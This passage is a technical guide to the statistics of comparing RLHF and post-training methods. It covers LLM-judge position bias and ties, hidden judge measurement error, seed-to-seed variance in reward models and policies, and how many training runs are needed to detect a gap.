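detectable margin = 2.8 · √((ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/n)

Here ω² is the data variance of the gap, K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per question, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the two models' prediction variances, which describe variation between sampled answers, not between training runs. In a hypothetical case with 198 questions, raising both K's from 1 to 10 lowers the margin from 13.2 to 7.5 points. More answers would lower it little further, because the data variance would remain.

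The standard error should be calculated from each question's average score, because K answers to one question don't count as K separate questions. When K is small, separate estimates of data variance and prediction noise also need a correction, because leftover prediction noise inflates the estimate of data variance. In a test with five answers per question, Wang found that the uncorrected estimate was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 questions.

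Lowering the sampling temperature makes a model's answers less random, but Miller advises against using it to reduce noise unless the team wants to study the model at the lower temperature. It changes the model's behaviour and can turn prediction variance into data variance, which averaging repeated answers can't remove. In one constructed example with true-or-false questions, a temperature of zero triples the data variance.

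Comparing a model with itself is a useful check on the whole procedure. In this comparison, which Kaplan calls a null test, the team collects two independent sets of answers from one model and analyses them as if they came from two models. The difference should be close to zero. If the difference is often statistically significant, the standard error is too small.

With enough answers, even a very small difference in average accuracy can be statistically significant, so the team must also decide how large a difference matters. Average accuracy may also be the wrong measure for the intended use. Wang describes one model that solves each problem in 10% of attempts and another that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. The second has the higher average, but the first is better if a reliable checker can pick the correct answer from many attempts.

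### Win rates from a judge

A win rate is already a paired result, because the judge compares both policies' responses to the same prompt. The main complications are the order in which the judge sees the responses and how to handle ties.

An AI judge's verdict can depend heavily on the order in which it sees two outputs. *BayesJudge* (2026) presented pairs of text summaries to three AI judges in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict with the order in 908 cases, and in 794 of these it chose whichever summary came second both times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 mismatches and little overall preference for either position, so a team can't assume that one judge is neutral because another was.

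*LaoBench* (2025), a benchmark for the Lao language, uses a protocol that also works for comparing RLHF models. It runs the judge twice on each prompt, reversing the order of the two responses the second time, and averages the outcomes into one score, counting a tie as half a win. If a verdict is unreadable, it queries the judge once more and records a tie if that also fails.

Suppose policy B wins in both orders on 190 of 500 prompts, policy A wins in both orders on 150, and the two orders give opposite verdicts on the other 160. If those 160 ties count as half a win each, B's win rate is (190 + 80)/500, or 54%. The standard error across the 500 prompt scores is 1.8 points and the p-value is about 0.03. Treating the 1,000 verdicts as independent would give 1.6 points and a p-value of 0.01, which overstates the evidence. Dropping the ties would raise the win rate to 56% but leave the p-value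 about the same, so a report needs to include the rule for counting ties.

A tie can mean that two responses are equally good or that the judge missed a difference between them. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) tested judges on pairs where it was known whether the responses were equally good or one was moderately better. A change to the judge's instructions that produces more ties may remove a bias, or it may make the judge less able to tell good responses from slightly worse ones. Testing the new instructions on some pairs with a known winner would show which.

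Reward models and AI judges that give numerical ratings can also produce ties. RewardBench 2 gives half a point when a judge rates the correct response and one other equally highly. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026), which compares training objectives for reward models, counts equal scores as an error. The same model can therefore have different accuracies on two benchmarks.

Swapping the order does not correct a judge's other mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) compared AI verdicts with human ones on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. The uncorrected win rates were biased for every judge tested, and the bias could change the ranking of models. Estimating the judge's errors on 10% of the data and correcting for them brought the average bias close to zero. A small team may therefore gain more from a modest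 set of human labels than from thousands of extra AI verdicts.

### Why reported errors can still be too small

A standard error based only on prompts leaves out variation from the choice of judge and the wording of the judge's instructions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that in applications to safety ratings and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included these choices. In the safety data, differences between three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and disagreements about particular items for another 16.7%.

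Adding prompts makes the confidence interval more likely to miss the average over all judges and instruction wordings, because the interval narrows around the result from one judge with one wording. In a simulation with Chatbot Arena data, nominal 95% intervals from one judge and one wording contained that average only 78% of the time at 2,000 comparisons.

The 53% to 70% figure doesn't apply directly to a gap between two models. If one judge is equally strict with both, its strictness cancels in the difference, but a preference for one model's style does not, and Messing's model does not estimate that interaction between judge and model. Such interactions can be large. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents on command-line tasks, the software that connects a model to its tools affected some models more than others, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The published intervals, which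 reflect only repeated attempts at the same 89 tasks, separated four of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models. When Messing included the additional variation, the intervals overlapped for all 16.

A team can leave this extra error out of the interval if it limits its claim to one named judge, but it needs several judges or human labels to claim that people would prefer B. For the safety data, Messing projected that using three judges and three wordings would reduce the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost.

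### Whether retraining would give the same winner

All of these methods compare two particular sets of weights, so none of them measures the variation between training runs.

Two finished models can differ significantly even if they come from the same method. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. If such models had the same underlying ability, about 5% of pairs should differ at the 5% level. Significant differences were more common than that on NQ, a question-answering benchmark, and rarer on HellaSwag, which tests common sense. Neither benchmark measures RLHF, but the NQ result shows how a test on shared prompts can correctly identify the better model without helping to choose a method.

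RewardBench 2 provides tentative evidence that the same can happen with reward models. Two of the reward models that Malik and colleagues used for PPO have the same base model, preference data, learning rate and number of epochs, but score 72.9 and 71.9. Another pair with matching settings scores 60.0 and 59.1. These differences most likely come from the training seed, which the experiments varied, although a second table in the paper gives slightly different scores for these models. A one-point difference is larger than 16 of the 20 gaps between neighbours on the list of leading models.

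*From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* trains models with several seeds for each objective and, like the Multi-Bootstrap, resamples both the seeds and the prompts.

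## Measuring how much results change between identical training runs

A team has to train the same recipe more than once to estimate σ, the run-to-run standard deviation. Starting with the baseline makes sense because the team can reuse those runs when comparing it with the new method.

### A procedure for estimating σ

1. Train the baseline several times from the same checkpoint, with the same data, settings and software. Change only the training seed.
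2. Check that the seed had an effect. A spread of zero may only mean that the seed controlled nothing of importance, as with the DPO variants in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* whose losses were byte-identical.
3. Stop every run at the same step and evaluate it with the same prompts, decoding settings, judge and software version.
4. Keep every run, including any that went badly, and save its result for each prompt.
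5. Calculate the variance of the scores and subtract the part that comes from evaluation.

The last step works because independent sources of variance add:

observed variance = σ² + evaluation variance

The team can estimate the evaluation variance by testing one finished run several times with new sampling seeds. The five runs of method A in the earlier example have an observed variance of 2.5. If repeated tests of one of them have a standard deviation of 1 point, the evaluation variance is 1. Subtracting it leaves σ² = 1.5, so σ is 1.22 points instead of 1.58. With greedy decoding, or a reward model that scores fixed responses, the evaluation variance is almost zero.

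With only a few runs, the subtraction can give a negative number. Such a result is compatible with no training variation, but it doesn't rule out some variation. A team that will evaluate its final comparison in exactly the same way can skip the subtraction, because the final scores will contain both kinds of noise. It needs the separate figures if it plans to change the number of answers per prompt.

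*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* shows that much of the apparent difference between training runs can come from variation between evaluations. The experiment used GRPO to train a model with 0.5 billion parameters on 1,023 mathematics problems with five training seeds, then listed the hard problems, which the model solved in at most 10% of attempts. With 32 attempts per problem, the lists from different training runs had an average overlap of 0.751, meaning that about 75% of the problems on either list were on both. Two evaluations of a single checkpoint had an overlap of only 0.798. Their disagreement of 20.2% is 81% as large as the 24.9% between training runs.

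The 81% figure applies to lists of hard problems in reinforcement learning with checkable answers, and it would probably be much lower for average scores. One lucky answer can move a problem across the 10% threshold, but luck mostly cancels out in an average over 1,023 problems. The overlap between two lists also rises slowly with more attempts per problem. It was 0.63 to 0.73 with 8 to 16 attempts, and is projected to reach 0.90 with 242.

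### Reward models with similar accuracy and different choices

Eisenstein and colleagues measured the effect of the seed on reward models by combining five pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds, giving 25 models for each of three tasks at each of three model sizes. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in a dialogue, and judging whether a summary is consistent with its source. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the 25 models' accuracy on held-out data of the same kind as the training data.

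| Parameters | Reddit summaries | Helpful replies | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8 ± 0.3 | 66.7 ± 0.7 | 86.7 ± 0.9 |
| 770 million | 69.3 ± 0.7 | 68.5 ± 0.4 | 88.3 ± 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 71.4 ± 0.8 | 69.2 ± 0.6 | 91.3 ± 0.5 |

The spread between identical runs is small, but it matters when two recipes have similar scores. If the standard deviation σ is 0.7 points, two reward models trained with the same recipe will differ by at least one point about 31% of the time. Larger models did not consistently vary less between runs.

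These figures include variation from pretraining, so reward models built on one public checkpoint may vary less. The two pairs of reward models with matching settings from Malik and colleagues allow a rough check. The pairs differ by 1.0 and 0.9 points on RewardBench 2, and dividing each difference by √2 gives estimates of σ of 0.7 and 0.6 points.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with similar accuracy often made different choices. When picking the best of 16 responses, two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time at every model size, for both Reddit summaries and helpful replies. Some of these disagreements may be harmless, since several of the 16 responses could be equally good. But models from other pretraining runs gave the selected responses significantly lower scores than models from the same pretraining run did, so the selections depended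 partly on peculiarities of one pretraining run.

Every 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy and compared how the reward models ranked them. The rankings became less correlated as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the models had different pretraining seeds. The policy was moving towards text unlike the preference data, and those data don't determine which scores are right for such text. A small spread in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the reward-model seed has a small effect on the policy.

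### Why raw reward scores exaggerate disagreement

One way to measure the spread of reward models is to give them all the same response and compare their scores. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan did this in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* with ten reward models based on Gemma-2B-it, a model with about 2 billion parameters. For preferred responses, scored on a scale from 1 to 20, the median variance was between 3.8 and 5.1, depending on the test set. A variance of 4 corresponds to a standard deviation of 2 points.

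Much of this variance has no effect on which response a model scores higher. Suppose one reward model scores a good response 12 and a bad one 9, while another scores them 16 and 13. The variance of the good response's score is 8, but both models score it 3 points above the bad one. The second model's scores are all 4 points higher, which doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss. Calculating the variance of the difference between the two scores removes such offsets. The table gives the average variances with and without this correction.

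| Test set | Variance of the preferred response's score | Variance of the gap between the two responses |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Chat-Hard | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

On the reasoning set, 98% of the variance disappears. The remaining variance still doesn't measure how often decisions change. If the models prefer the good response by 6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, the variance of the gap is 2.25, but the models will almost always agree. A model that uses a wider range of scores also increases the variance without changing any ranking. Measuring either accuracy or the share of pairs that two models rank differently avoids both problems.

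The ten models were also less independent than "independently trained" suggests. Banerjee and colleagues first trained one complete reward model, then attached nine more scoring layers to the same network, froze the network and trained only the ten layers. This took 7 hours, whereas each additional full model would have taken 51. The scoring layers saw the same batches in the same order, so their differences came almost entirely from their starting values, and ten full training runs could disagree more.

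Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, describe ten reward models with the same base model, preference data, number of training steps and smallest median variance as the other paper. The two papers almost certainly report one experiment, so their agreement is not a replication.

### Policies trained on rewards or preferences

The second paper also repeats PPO unusually many times. Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 policies with ordinary PPO in each of seven settings, and another 80 with a version that moves the policy less where the reward is uncertain. In one setting they trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using the average score of the ten scoring layers as the reward. A larger reward model then graded the finished policies. The grades of the ordinary PPO policies averaged 0.31, with a standard deviation of 0.28. About 29% of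 these policies did no better than the model's average before training, so a team with a single run could easily have concluded that PPO doesn't help.

This standard deviation includes evaluation noise, because each policy generated one response per prompt. Banerjee and colleagues also tested the untrained model 80 times, which is the right control for separating this noise from differences between training runs. In the other six settings, the training reward was drawn at random from an interval supplied by an AI judge. The spread in those settings therefore includes noise that the experimenters added deliberately, so it is a poor guide to ordinary RLHF.

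In the GPT-2 setting, the cautious version of PPO had a standard deviation of only 0.11, while its average of 0.34 was not significantly different from that of ordinary PPO. Two methods can therefore have very different values of σ on the same model and data, so a team that measures σ only for its baseline can't assume the new method is equally stable.

Lin, Yang and colleagues (*CaveBench*, 2026) compared preference methods on a 9-billion-parameter vision-language model that had to infer hidden physical operations from images. They started from one fine-tuned model that solved 20.0% of the hardest questions and applied DPO, SimPO (a variant of DPO that needs no reference policy) and KTO, which learns from responses labelled individually as good or bad. SimPO reached 31.8% averaged over two seeds, DPO 30.5% and KTO 14.5%. KTO's results must also include averages over several runs, because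 it scored 38.2% on one set of 200 questions, where a single run can only score a multiple of 0.5%.

An average of two runs doesn't show how far apart they were, but we can calculate how small σ would have to be for a gap between methods to be significant. With two runs per method, the 17.3-point gap between SimPO and KTO is significant if σ is below about 4.0 points. The 1.3-point gap between SimPO and DPO would require a σ below 0.3 points, even if DPO also had two runs. KTO is probably worse on this task, but these results aren't enough to rank SimPO and DPO.

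### Policies trained in other ways

The remaining experiments did not use preference data. They help show how training noise can behave, but their numbers should not be used as estimates of σ for an RLHF experiment.

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to decide when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. They used GRPO with two objectives. One rewarded only correct decisions, and the other added a bonus when the decision depended on the model's written reasoning. They measured this dependence by counting how many more decisions changed when they replaced the reasoning with filler text than when they cut it in half. They trained with three seeds per objective.

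| Objective | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 4.6 | −7.0 | 11.0 | 2.9 | 9.1 |
| Correctness and dependence | 8.0 | 11.0 | 6.3 | 8.4 | 2.4 |

The figures are in percentage points. For the first objective, the effect changes sign between seeds, although each run's effect is significant when conversations are the units of analysis. The negative result has a p-value of 0.0015. Running only seed 2 would have given strong evidence for the opposite of what seed 3 shows. The comparison between objectives also changes with the seed, as the bonus is ahead with the first seed and behind with the third. Across all the runs, its advantage is 5.6 points, with a standard error of 5.4.

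The p-values imply that evaluation noise gives each run's score a standard error of roughly 2 points, or a variance of about 4. The observed variance between runs is 83 for the first objective, so nearly all of it comes from training. For the second objective it is only 5.7, and evaluation noise could account for most of it. The second objective may be more stable, but three runs each are too few to establish this. If scores are normally distributed, two equally variable objectives would differ in spread by at least this much about 13% of the time.

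In *MLToolBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to carry out machine-learning projects. They compared rewarding only the final outcome with a method they call SPICE, which also rewards each step. Over three reinforcement learning seeds, SPICE averaged 68.7% on familiar kinds of task and the outcome-only method averaged 47.9%, a gap much larger than any plausible noise. The main experiment, with one run of each method, had given 69.2% and 48.0%.

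The close match suggests that σ is small but doesn't measure it, because a high run and a low run can cancel out in an average. Each score comes from 250 attempts, so evaluation alone could add a standard deviation of up to 2.9 points for SPICE and 3.2 for the outcome-only method. Still, with three runs per method, a gap of 20.8 points is significant for any σ below about 9 points. On tasks from new sources, the averages were 48.0% and 43.0%, and that 5-point gap is significant only if σ is below 2.2. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that all the runs started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, so the comparison excludes variation from the earlier training stage.

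The clearest example of a large spread comes from supervised fine-tuning. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes a project to make a 36-billion-parameter model reason in Greek. The team spent weeks comparing training data and recipes using single runs, then trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed.

| Seed | Mean score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
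|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The standard deviation is 4.4 points and the range is 7.7, larger than any effect of data or recipe the team had measured. This result overturned five conclusions the team had already written down. Decoding was greedy and the questions were fixed, so the spread comes from training.

Logic accounts for about 6.5 of the 7.6 points by which seed 43 fell below the average of the other two seeds, if the mean gives mathematics, common sense and logic equal weight. The logic questions ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown, and the score averages the success rates for the three answers, so a change in how the model answers one type of question can shift the whole benchmark average. In one case, changing the seed reduced the success rate for true statements from 84.7% to 17.3% because the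 model had started answering "unknown" instead, while the rates for false and unknown statements did not change.

Other measurements barely changed between runs. All three runs reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning length was between 132 and 152 words. Each metric needs its own estimate of σ, even when the estimates come from the same runs.

### How precisely a few runs determine σ

The standard deviation from a handful of runs is itself a rough estimate. If scores are normally distributed and s is the standard deviation of k runs, then (k − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. Solving for σ gives a 95% interval:

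s · √((k − 1)/χ²₀.₉₇₅) to s · √((k − 1)/χ²₀.₀₂₅)

With three runs, the two chi-squared values are 7.38 and 0.051, so the interval for the Greek experiment runs from 4.4 × 0.52 = 2.3 points to 4.4 × 6.3 = 28 points. The next table shows how the interval would narrow if more runs had given the same estimate.

| Runs | Interval as a multiple of s | Interval for s = 4.4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 to 32 | 2.0 to 140 |
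| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 2.3 to 28 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 2.6 to 13 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 3.0 to 8.0 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 | 3.3 to 6.4 |
| 80 | 0.87 to 1.2 | 3.8 to 5.2 |

Scores between 0 and 100 cannot have a standard deviation of 140, so two runs put no useful upper limit on σ. The first few additional runs narrow the interval the most. For method A, with five runs and an estimate of 1.58 points, the interval is 0.9 to 4.5.

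A small team can estimate σ more precisely by pooling runs from several recipes, provided that the recipes have about the same σ. To get the pooled variance, the team multiplies the variance within each recipe by that recipe's number of runs minus one, adds up the results and divides by the sum of the multipliers. Differences between the recipes' averages don't affect the result. Ten recipes with two runs each give ten degrees of freedom, as many as eleven runs of one recipe, and an interval for σ from 0.70 to 1.8 times the estimate. Pooling methods A and B, with five runs each, narrows the interval to between 1.1 and 3.0 points.

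All of these intervals assume normally distributed scores, which the Greek results make doubtful. Two runs are 0.2 points apart and the third is more than 7 points lower, which looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary scatter. If a fraction p of runs fail and lose D points, failures alone contribute

p(1 − p)D²

to the variance. With D = 7.6, a failure rate of one in three gives a standard deviation of 3.6 points, and a rate of one in ten gives 2.3. One failure in three runs says very little about the true rate, for which the exact 95% interval extends from about 1% to 91%.

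σ can also look far too small when a few runs happen to miss an occasional failure. If one run in ten fails, a set of three will contain no failures 73% of the time, and the estimate will reflect only the small scatter among successful runs. Discarding a bad run has the same effect. Without seed 43, the Greek experiment would have given a standard deviation of 0.14 points, about a thirtieth of the actual figure. A run with a proven technical fault, such as a corrupted data file, can be repeated, but a low score is not proof of a fault. A report is more informative if it lists every score and counts failures separately, using a definition of failure chosen before training.

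### When σ may come from earlier work

A team needs an estimate of σ before it starts, because σ determines how many runs a comparison needs. The team may be unable to afford a ten-run pilot study, and published estimates differ widely.

| Source | Training | Runs | Estimate of σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Reward models | 25 per task and size | 0.3 to 1.2 points of accuracy |
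| Malik and colleagues | Reward models | Two pairs | 0.6 and 0.7 points of accuracy |
| Banerjee and colleagues | PPO on GPT-2 with a reward model | 80 | 0.28 reward units, including evaluation noise |
| Yang and colleagues | Image generator with a reward model | 3 | 0.06 and 0.04 on two benchmark scales |
| *WinDOM* | Reinforcement learning for locating items on a screen | 3 | 0.2 to 0.5 points, estimated from the range |
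| Mendi and Bent | GRPO with checkable answers | 3 per objective | 9.1 and 2.4 points of dependence on reasoning |
| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* | Supervised fine-tuning | 3 | 4.4 points |

The largest estimate in accuracy points is about twenty times the smallest, so no single value applies to language models in general. Borrowing an estimate from an earlier experiment is reasonable when that experiment used the same metric, benchmark and training method, and a similar base model and amount of data. It must also have repeated the same training stages, not just the evaluation.

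Applying a measured spread to other models needs caution, even within one project. The Greek team measured its spread on one configuration of one model, and *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* calls applying it to other model families "an assumption carried across". The warning that single runs are unreliable applies more widely than the 4.4-point figure.

A team can check a borrowed value of σ with just two baseline runs. If σ is 0.7 points, the runs should differ by more than 1.96 × √2 × 0.7 = 1.9 points only 5% of the time, so a larger gap is a good reason to plan with a higher σ. A smaller gap is only weak confirmation, because even if the true σ were 1.4 points, twice the borrowed value, two runs would fall within 1.9 points of each other about two-thirds of the time. Planning with a value towards the upper end of the plausible range is therefore safer. The final test should rely on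 the spread among the team's own runs, with the borrowed figure used only for planning.

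## Calculating the detectable margin and the number of runs

Once a team has estimated σ, it can calculate how many runs of each method it needs to detect a gap of a given size. It can also calculate the smallest gap it can detect within its budget.

### From σ to the number of runs

If the team trains each method n times and σ is the same for both, the gap between the averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n).

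As in the comparison of finished models, the detectable margin Δ is 2.8 standard errors: z₁ = 1.96 for significance in a two-sided 5% test, plus z₂ = 0.84 for 80% power. Bloom (1995), in *Minimum Detectable Effects*, derived margins in this way for trials of job-training programmes. For training runs, the margin is

Δ = (z₁ + z₂) · σ · √(2/n) ≈ 3.96σ/√n

Squaring this and solving for n gives the number of runs per arm:

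n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ²/Δ² ≈ 15.7 · (σ/Δ)²

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many runs.

Bloom used a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement. This lowers the sum of the multipliers from 2.80 to 2.49 and the number of runs by about 21%. Bloom argued that the test should match the decision, which is the same whether a programme has no effect or does harm. The argument also applies to a team that will adopt B only if it beats A. But the team has to choose the direction before seeing the scores, because choosing it afterwards doubles the rate of false alarms. A one-sided test also can't show that B is worse, which is often worth knowing.

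Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book subtitled *What Broke & Why*, applies the two-sided formula to reinforcement learning with checkable answers on one or a few GPUs. Verma's runs had a standard deviation of about 5 points, which leads to these requirements:

| True gain (points) | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| 5 | 16 |
| 3 | 44 |
| 2 | 99 |

Verma's conclusion that most published gains of around two points come from far too few runs is correct if σ is 5 points, but the number of runs needed grows with the square of σ. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the standard deviation of a single run as 0.80 points, and with that σ the formula requires only three runs per arm for a two-point gain. Both values of σ come from training on mathematics with checkable answers rather than from RLHF.

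For the standard deviation in the formula, Verma warns against using the variation between checkpoints of one run, the sampling error of the test set or the spread among prompts.

Raising the required power from 80% to 90% raises z₂ to 1.28 and the number of runs by about a third. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* uses 90%. With a σ of 4.4 points, it calculates that detecting its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per arm, and an effect of 3.2 points about 40. At 80% power, the formula gives 8 and 30.

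### Correcting for a small number of runs

The formula treats σ as known, but the team usually has to estimate it from the few runs it is comparing, so the final test needs the higher threshold from Student's t distribution. J-PAL's *Research Resources*, a guide from a research centre that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, replaces both z values with t values:

Δ ≈ (t₁ + t₂) · σ · √(2/n)

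With n runs per arm, the t distribution has 2n − 2 degrees of freedom. For three runs per arm, t₁ is 2.78 and t₂ is 0.94, so the margin is 3.03σ instead of the 2.29σ that the z values give. This is still an approximation. The exact calculation uses the noncentral t distribution, which describes the test statistic when there is a real gap, and gives 3.07σ.

The next table gives exact margins for a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, assuming normally distributed scores, equal spreads and independent runs. The second column gives the margins from the simpler formula with z values.

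| Runs per arm | Margin from z values | Exact margin | σ = 0.5 points | σ = 1 point | σ = 2 points | σ = 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.80σ | 5.65σ | 2.8 | 5.7 | 11.3 | 28.3 |
| 3 | 2.29σ | 3.07σ | 1.5 | 3.1 | 6.1 | 15.4 |
| 4 | 1.98σ | 2.38σ | 1.2 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 11.9 |
| 5 | 1.77σ | 2.02σ | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 10.1 |
| 6 | 1.62σ | 1.80σ | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 9.0 |
| 8 | 1.40σ | 1.51σ | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 7.5 |
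| 10 | 1.25σ | 1.32σ | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 0.99σ | 1.02σ | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| 20 | 0.89σ | 0.91σ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 4.5 |

Of the increases in the table, adding a third run per arm reduces the detectable margin most per added run, cutting it almost in half. From ten runs on, the correction is small, and it raises Verma's requirements only to 17, 45 and 100 runs.

With a σ of 1.58 points, reliably detecting a two-point difference between methods A and B takes 11 runs per method, six more than the team ran. Comparisons of reward models often need fewer runs. If σ is 0.7 points, a typical value in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues, three runs per model are enough to detect a gap of 2.1 points, and nine are enough to detect a gap of one point.

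The table also resolves a contradiction in Verma's chapter. A chart labels an observed gain of 5 points "suggestive" with three runs and "defensible" with 16, but its caption labels the same gain defensible with three. The caption is wrong for a σ of 5 points. With three runs per arm, a measured gap of 5 points has a p-value of 0.29, and a true gap of 5 points would reach significance only about 16% of the time. Three runs per arm would be enough if σ were 1.6 points or less.

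The chart's rows show observed gains, while the formula uses true gains. Nine runs per arm are enough for significance if the measured gap and the measured spread are both exactly 5 points. But a team that plans for nine runs per arm has only about an even chance of detecting a true 5-point gain, because the measured gap will be smaller than 5 points half of the time.

A team with a reliable σ from many earlier runs can also use it in the final test, and the margins from z values then apply. This helps most with two runs per arm, where the margin falls from 5.65σ to 2.80σ. It is valid only if the new runs have the same σ. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* used two seeds for most settings and acknowledges that some pairs of seeds differ by much more than its standard deviation of 0.80 points.

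Testing whether a gain changes between settings takes even more runs. In one comparison, *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* reports a gain of 2.01 points over uniform sampling of the training problems. With a LoRA adapter of twice the rank, and so twice the size, the gain was 0.48. If each arm had two runs and σ is 0.80, each gain has a standard error of 0.80 points, and the drop of 1.53 points has a standard error of 1.13. The first gain is then 2.5 standard errors from zero, but the drop is only 1.4, so the evidence that the gain depends on the adapter is weak. Detecting a difference between two gains takes twice as many runs per arm as detecting a single gain of the same size, and four times as many in total because there are four arms instead of two.

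### Planning when σ is uncertain

The number of runs needed grows roughly with the square of σ, so a plan depends heavily on how well σ is estimated. The ten runs of methods A and B gave a 95% interval for σ of 1.1 to 3.0 points. Detecting a two-point gap takes 6 runs per arm at the lower end and 37 at the upper end. The estimate in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* comes from only three runs and has an interval of 2.3 to 28 points. Its figure is 11 runs for a 6.3-point effect, but the number needed could be as low as 3 or higher than 400.

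Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, show how a small pilot can lead to an experiment that is too small. In their example, σ is 1, the true gap is 0.9 and the test is one-sided, so 80% power requires 17 runs per arm. A five-run pilot can easily underestimate σ as 0.6, which reduces the plan to seven runs per arm and the actual power to about 48%.

Colas and colleagues recommend a pilot of at least 20 runs and a final experiment larger than the formula requires. Twenty pilot runs may cost more than a small team's entire experiment, but the team can partly protect against underestimating σ by planning with a higher value. If scores are normally distributed, there is a 20% chance that the true σ is more than 2.1 times the estimate from three runs, 1.6 times the estimate from five or 1.3 times the estimate from ten. Multiplying the estimate by that factor makes the planned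 experiment large enough in 80% of cases. After a pilot of five runs, the team would plan about 2.4 times as many runs as it would with the unadjusted estimate.

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) tested how misleading small samples can be by training eight methods on eight simulated control tasks, with 20 seeds for each combination. They expressed the half-width of the 95% confidence interval as a percentage of the average score. Averaged over the tasks, this half-width fell from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. With ten seeds, it still ranged from about 5% on the easiest tasks to 30% on the hardest.

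On two of the eight tasks, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three. The first three runs happened to give similar scores, but the spread across all 20 was much larger. For a single method with normally distributed scores, a standard t interval from three runs would be narrower than one from 20 only about 3% of the time. Tomilin and colleagues averaged the widths over eight methods, which should make this even rarer, so occasional extreme runs are a plausible explanation. Simulated control tasks may produce more of these runs than RLHF does, but the Greek fine-tuning experiment had one among only three runs.

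Simulations can show whether the formula works when scores aren't normally distributed. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker’s Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tried normal, skewed and two-peaked distributions. They report that 80% power requires more than 50 runs per arm for a gap of 0.5σ and close to 20 for a gap of σ, in line with the 64 and 17 from the exact calculation. For a gap of 2σ they recommend slightly more than ten, although the exact calculation gives only six. This difference is another reason to plan some extra runs in very small experiments.

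Reporting a margin is useful even when σ is poorly known, if the report also gives the number of runs the margin is based on. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with checkable answers, makes no claim that depends on a difference smaller than about 3 points, its estimated detectable margin. The margin's allowance for variation between runs comes from only two training seeds of the control method, so 3 points could be much too low.

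A team should estimate σ from the pilot, but set Δ to the smallest improvement that would justify switching methods. If it uses the gap it saw in the pilot as Δ, it will often choose too few runs, because a promising pilot gap is likely to be larger than the true one.

### Uneven numbers of runs

The two methods don't need the same number of runs. With n_A runs of one method and n_B of the other, the variance of the gap between their means is σ²(1/n_A + 1/n_B). Bloom calculated that a 60/40 split increases the detectable margin by 2% compared with an even split, and a 70/30 split by 9%. A team can therefore compare three new runs with seven old baseline runs and detect nearly as small a gap as with five of each, as long as the old runs used the same checkpoint, data and software.

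Extra runs of the baseline, A, have limited value if the number of runs of the new method, B, stays fixed. With three runs of B, the standard error of the difference can't fall below σ/√3 even with unlimited runs of A, which is 29% less than with three runs of each.

If several new methods share one baseline, the baseline should get more runs than each new method because it appears in every comparison. For a fixed total number of runs, the variance of each gap is smallest when the baseline gets √g times as many runs as each of the g new methods. With four new methods, a team could train the baseline six times and each new method three times, for a total of 18 runs. The variance of each gap is then σ²(1/6 + 1/3) = 0.5σ². An even design would need four runs of all five methods, or 20 in total, to reach the same variance.

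The noisier method should also get more runs. The variance of the gap is σ_A²/n_A + σ_B²/n_B, so the best split makes n_A and n_B proportional to σ_A and σ_B. In the GPT-2 experiment of Banerjee and colleagues, ordinary PPO had a standard deviation of 0.28 and the cautious version 0.11, so the ideal ratio would be about 2.5 to 1 in favor of ordinary PPO. A team that doesn't know which method is noisier should split the runs evenly.

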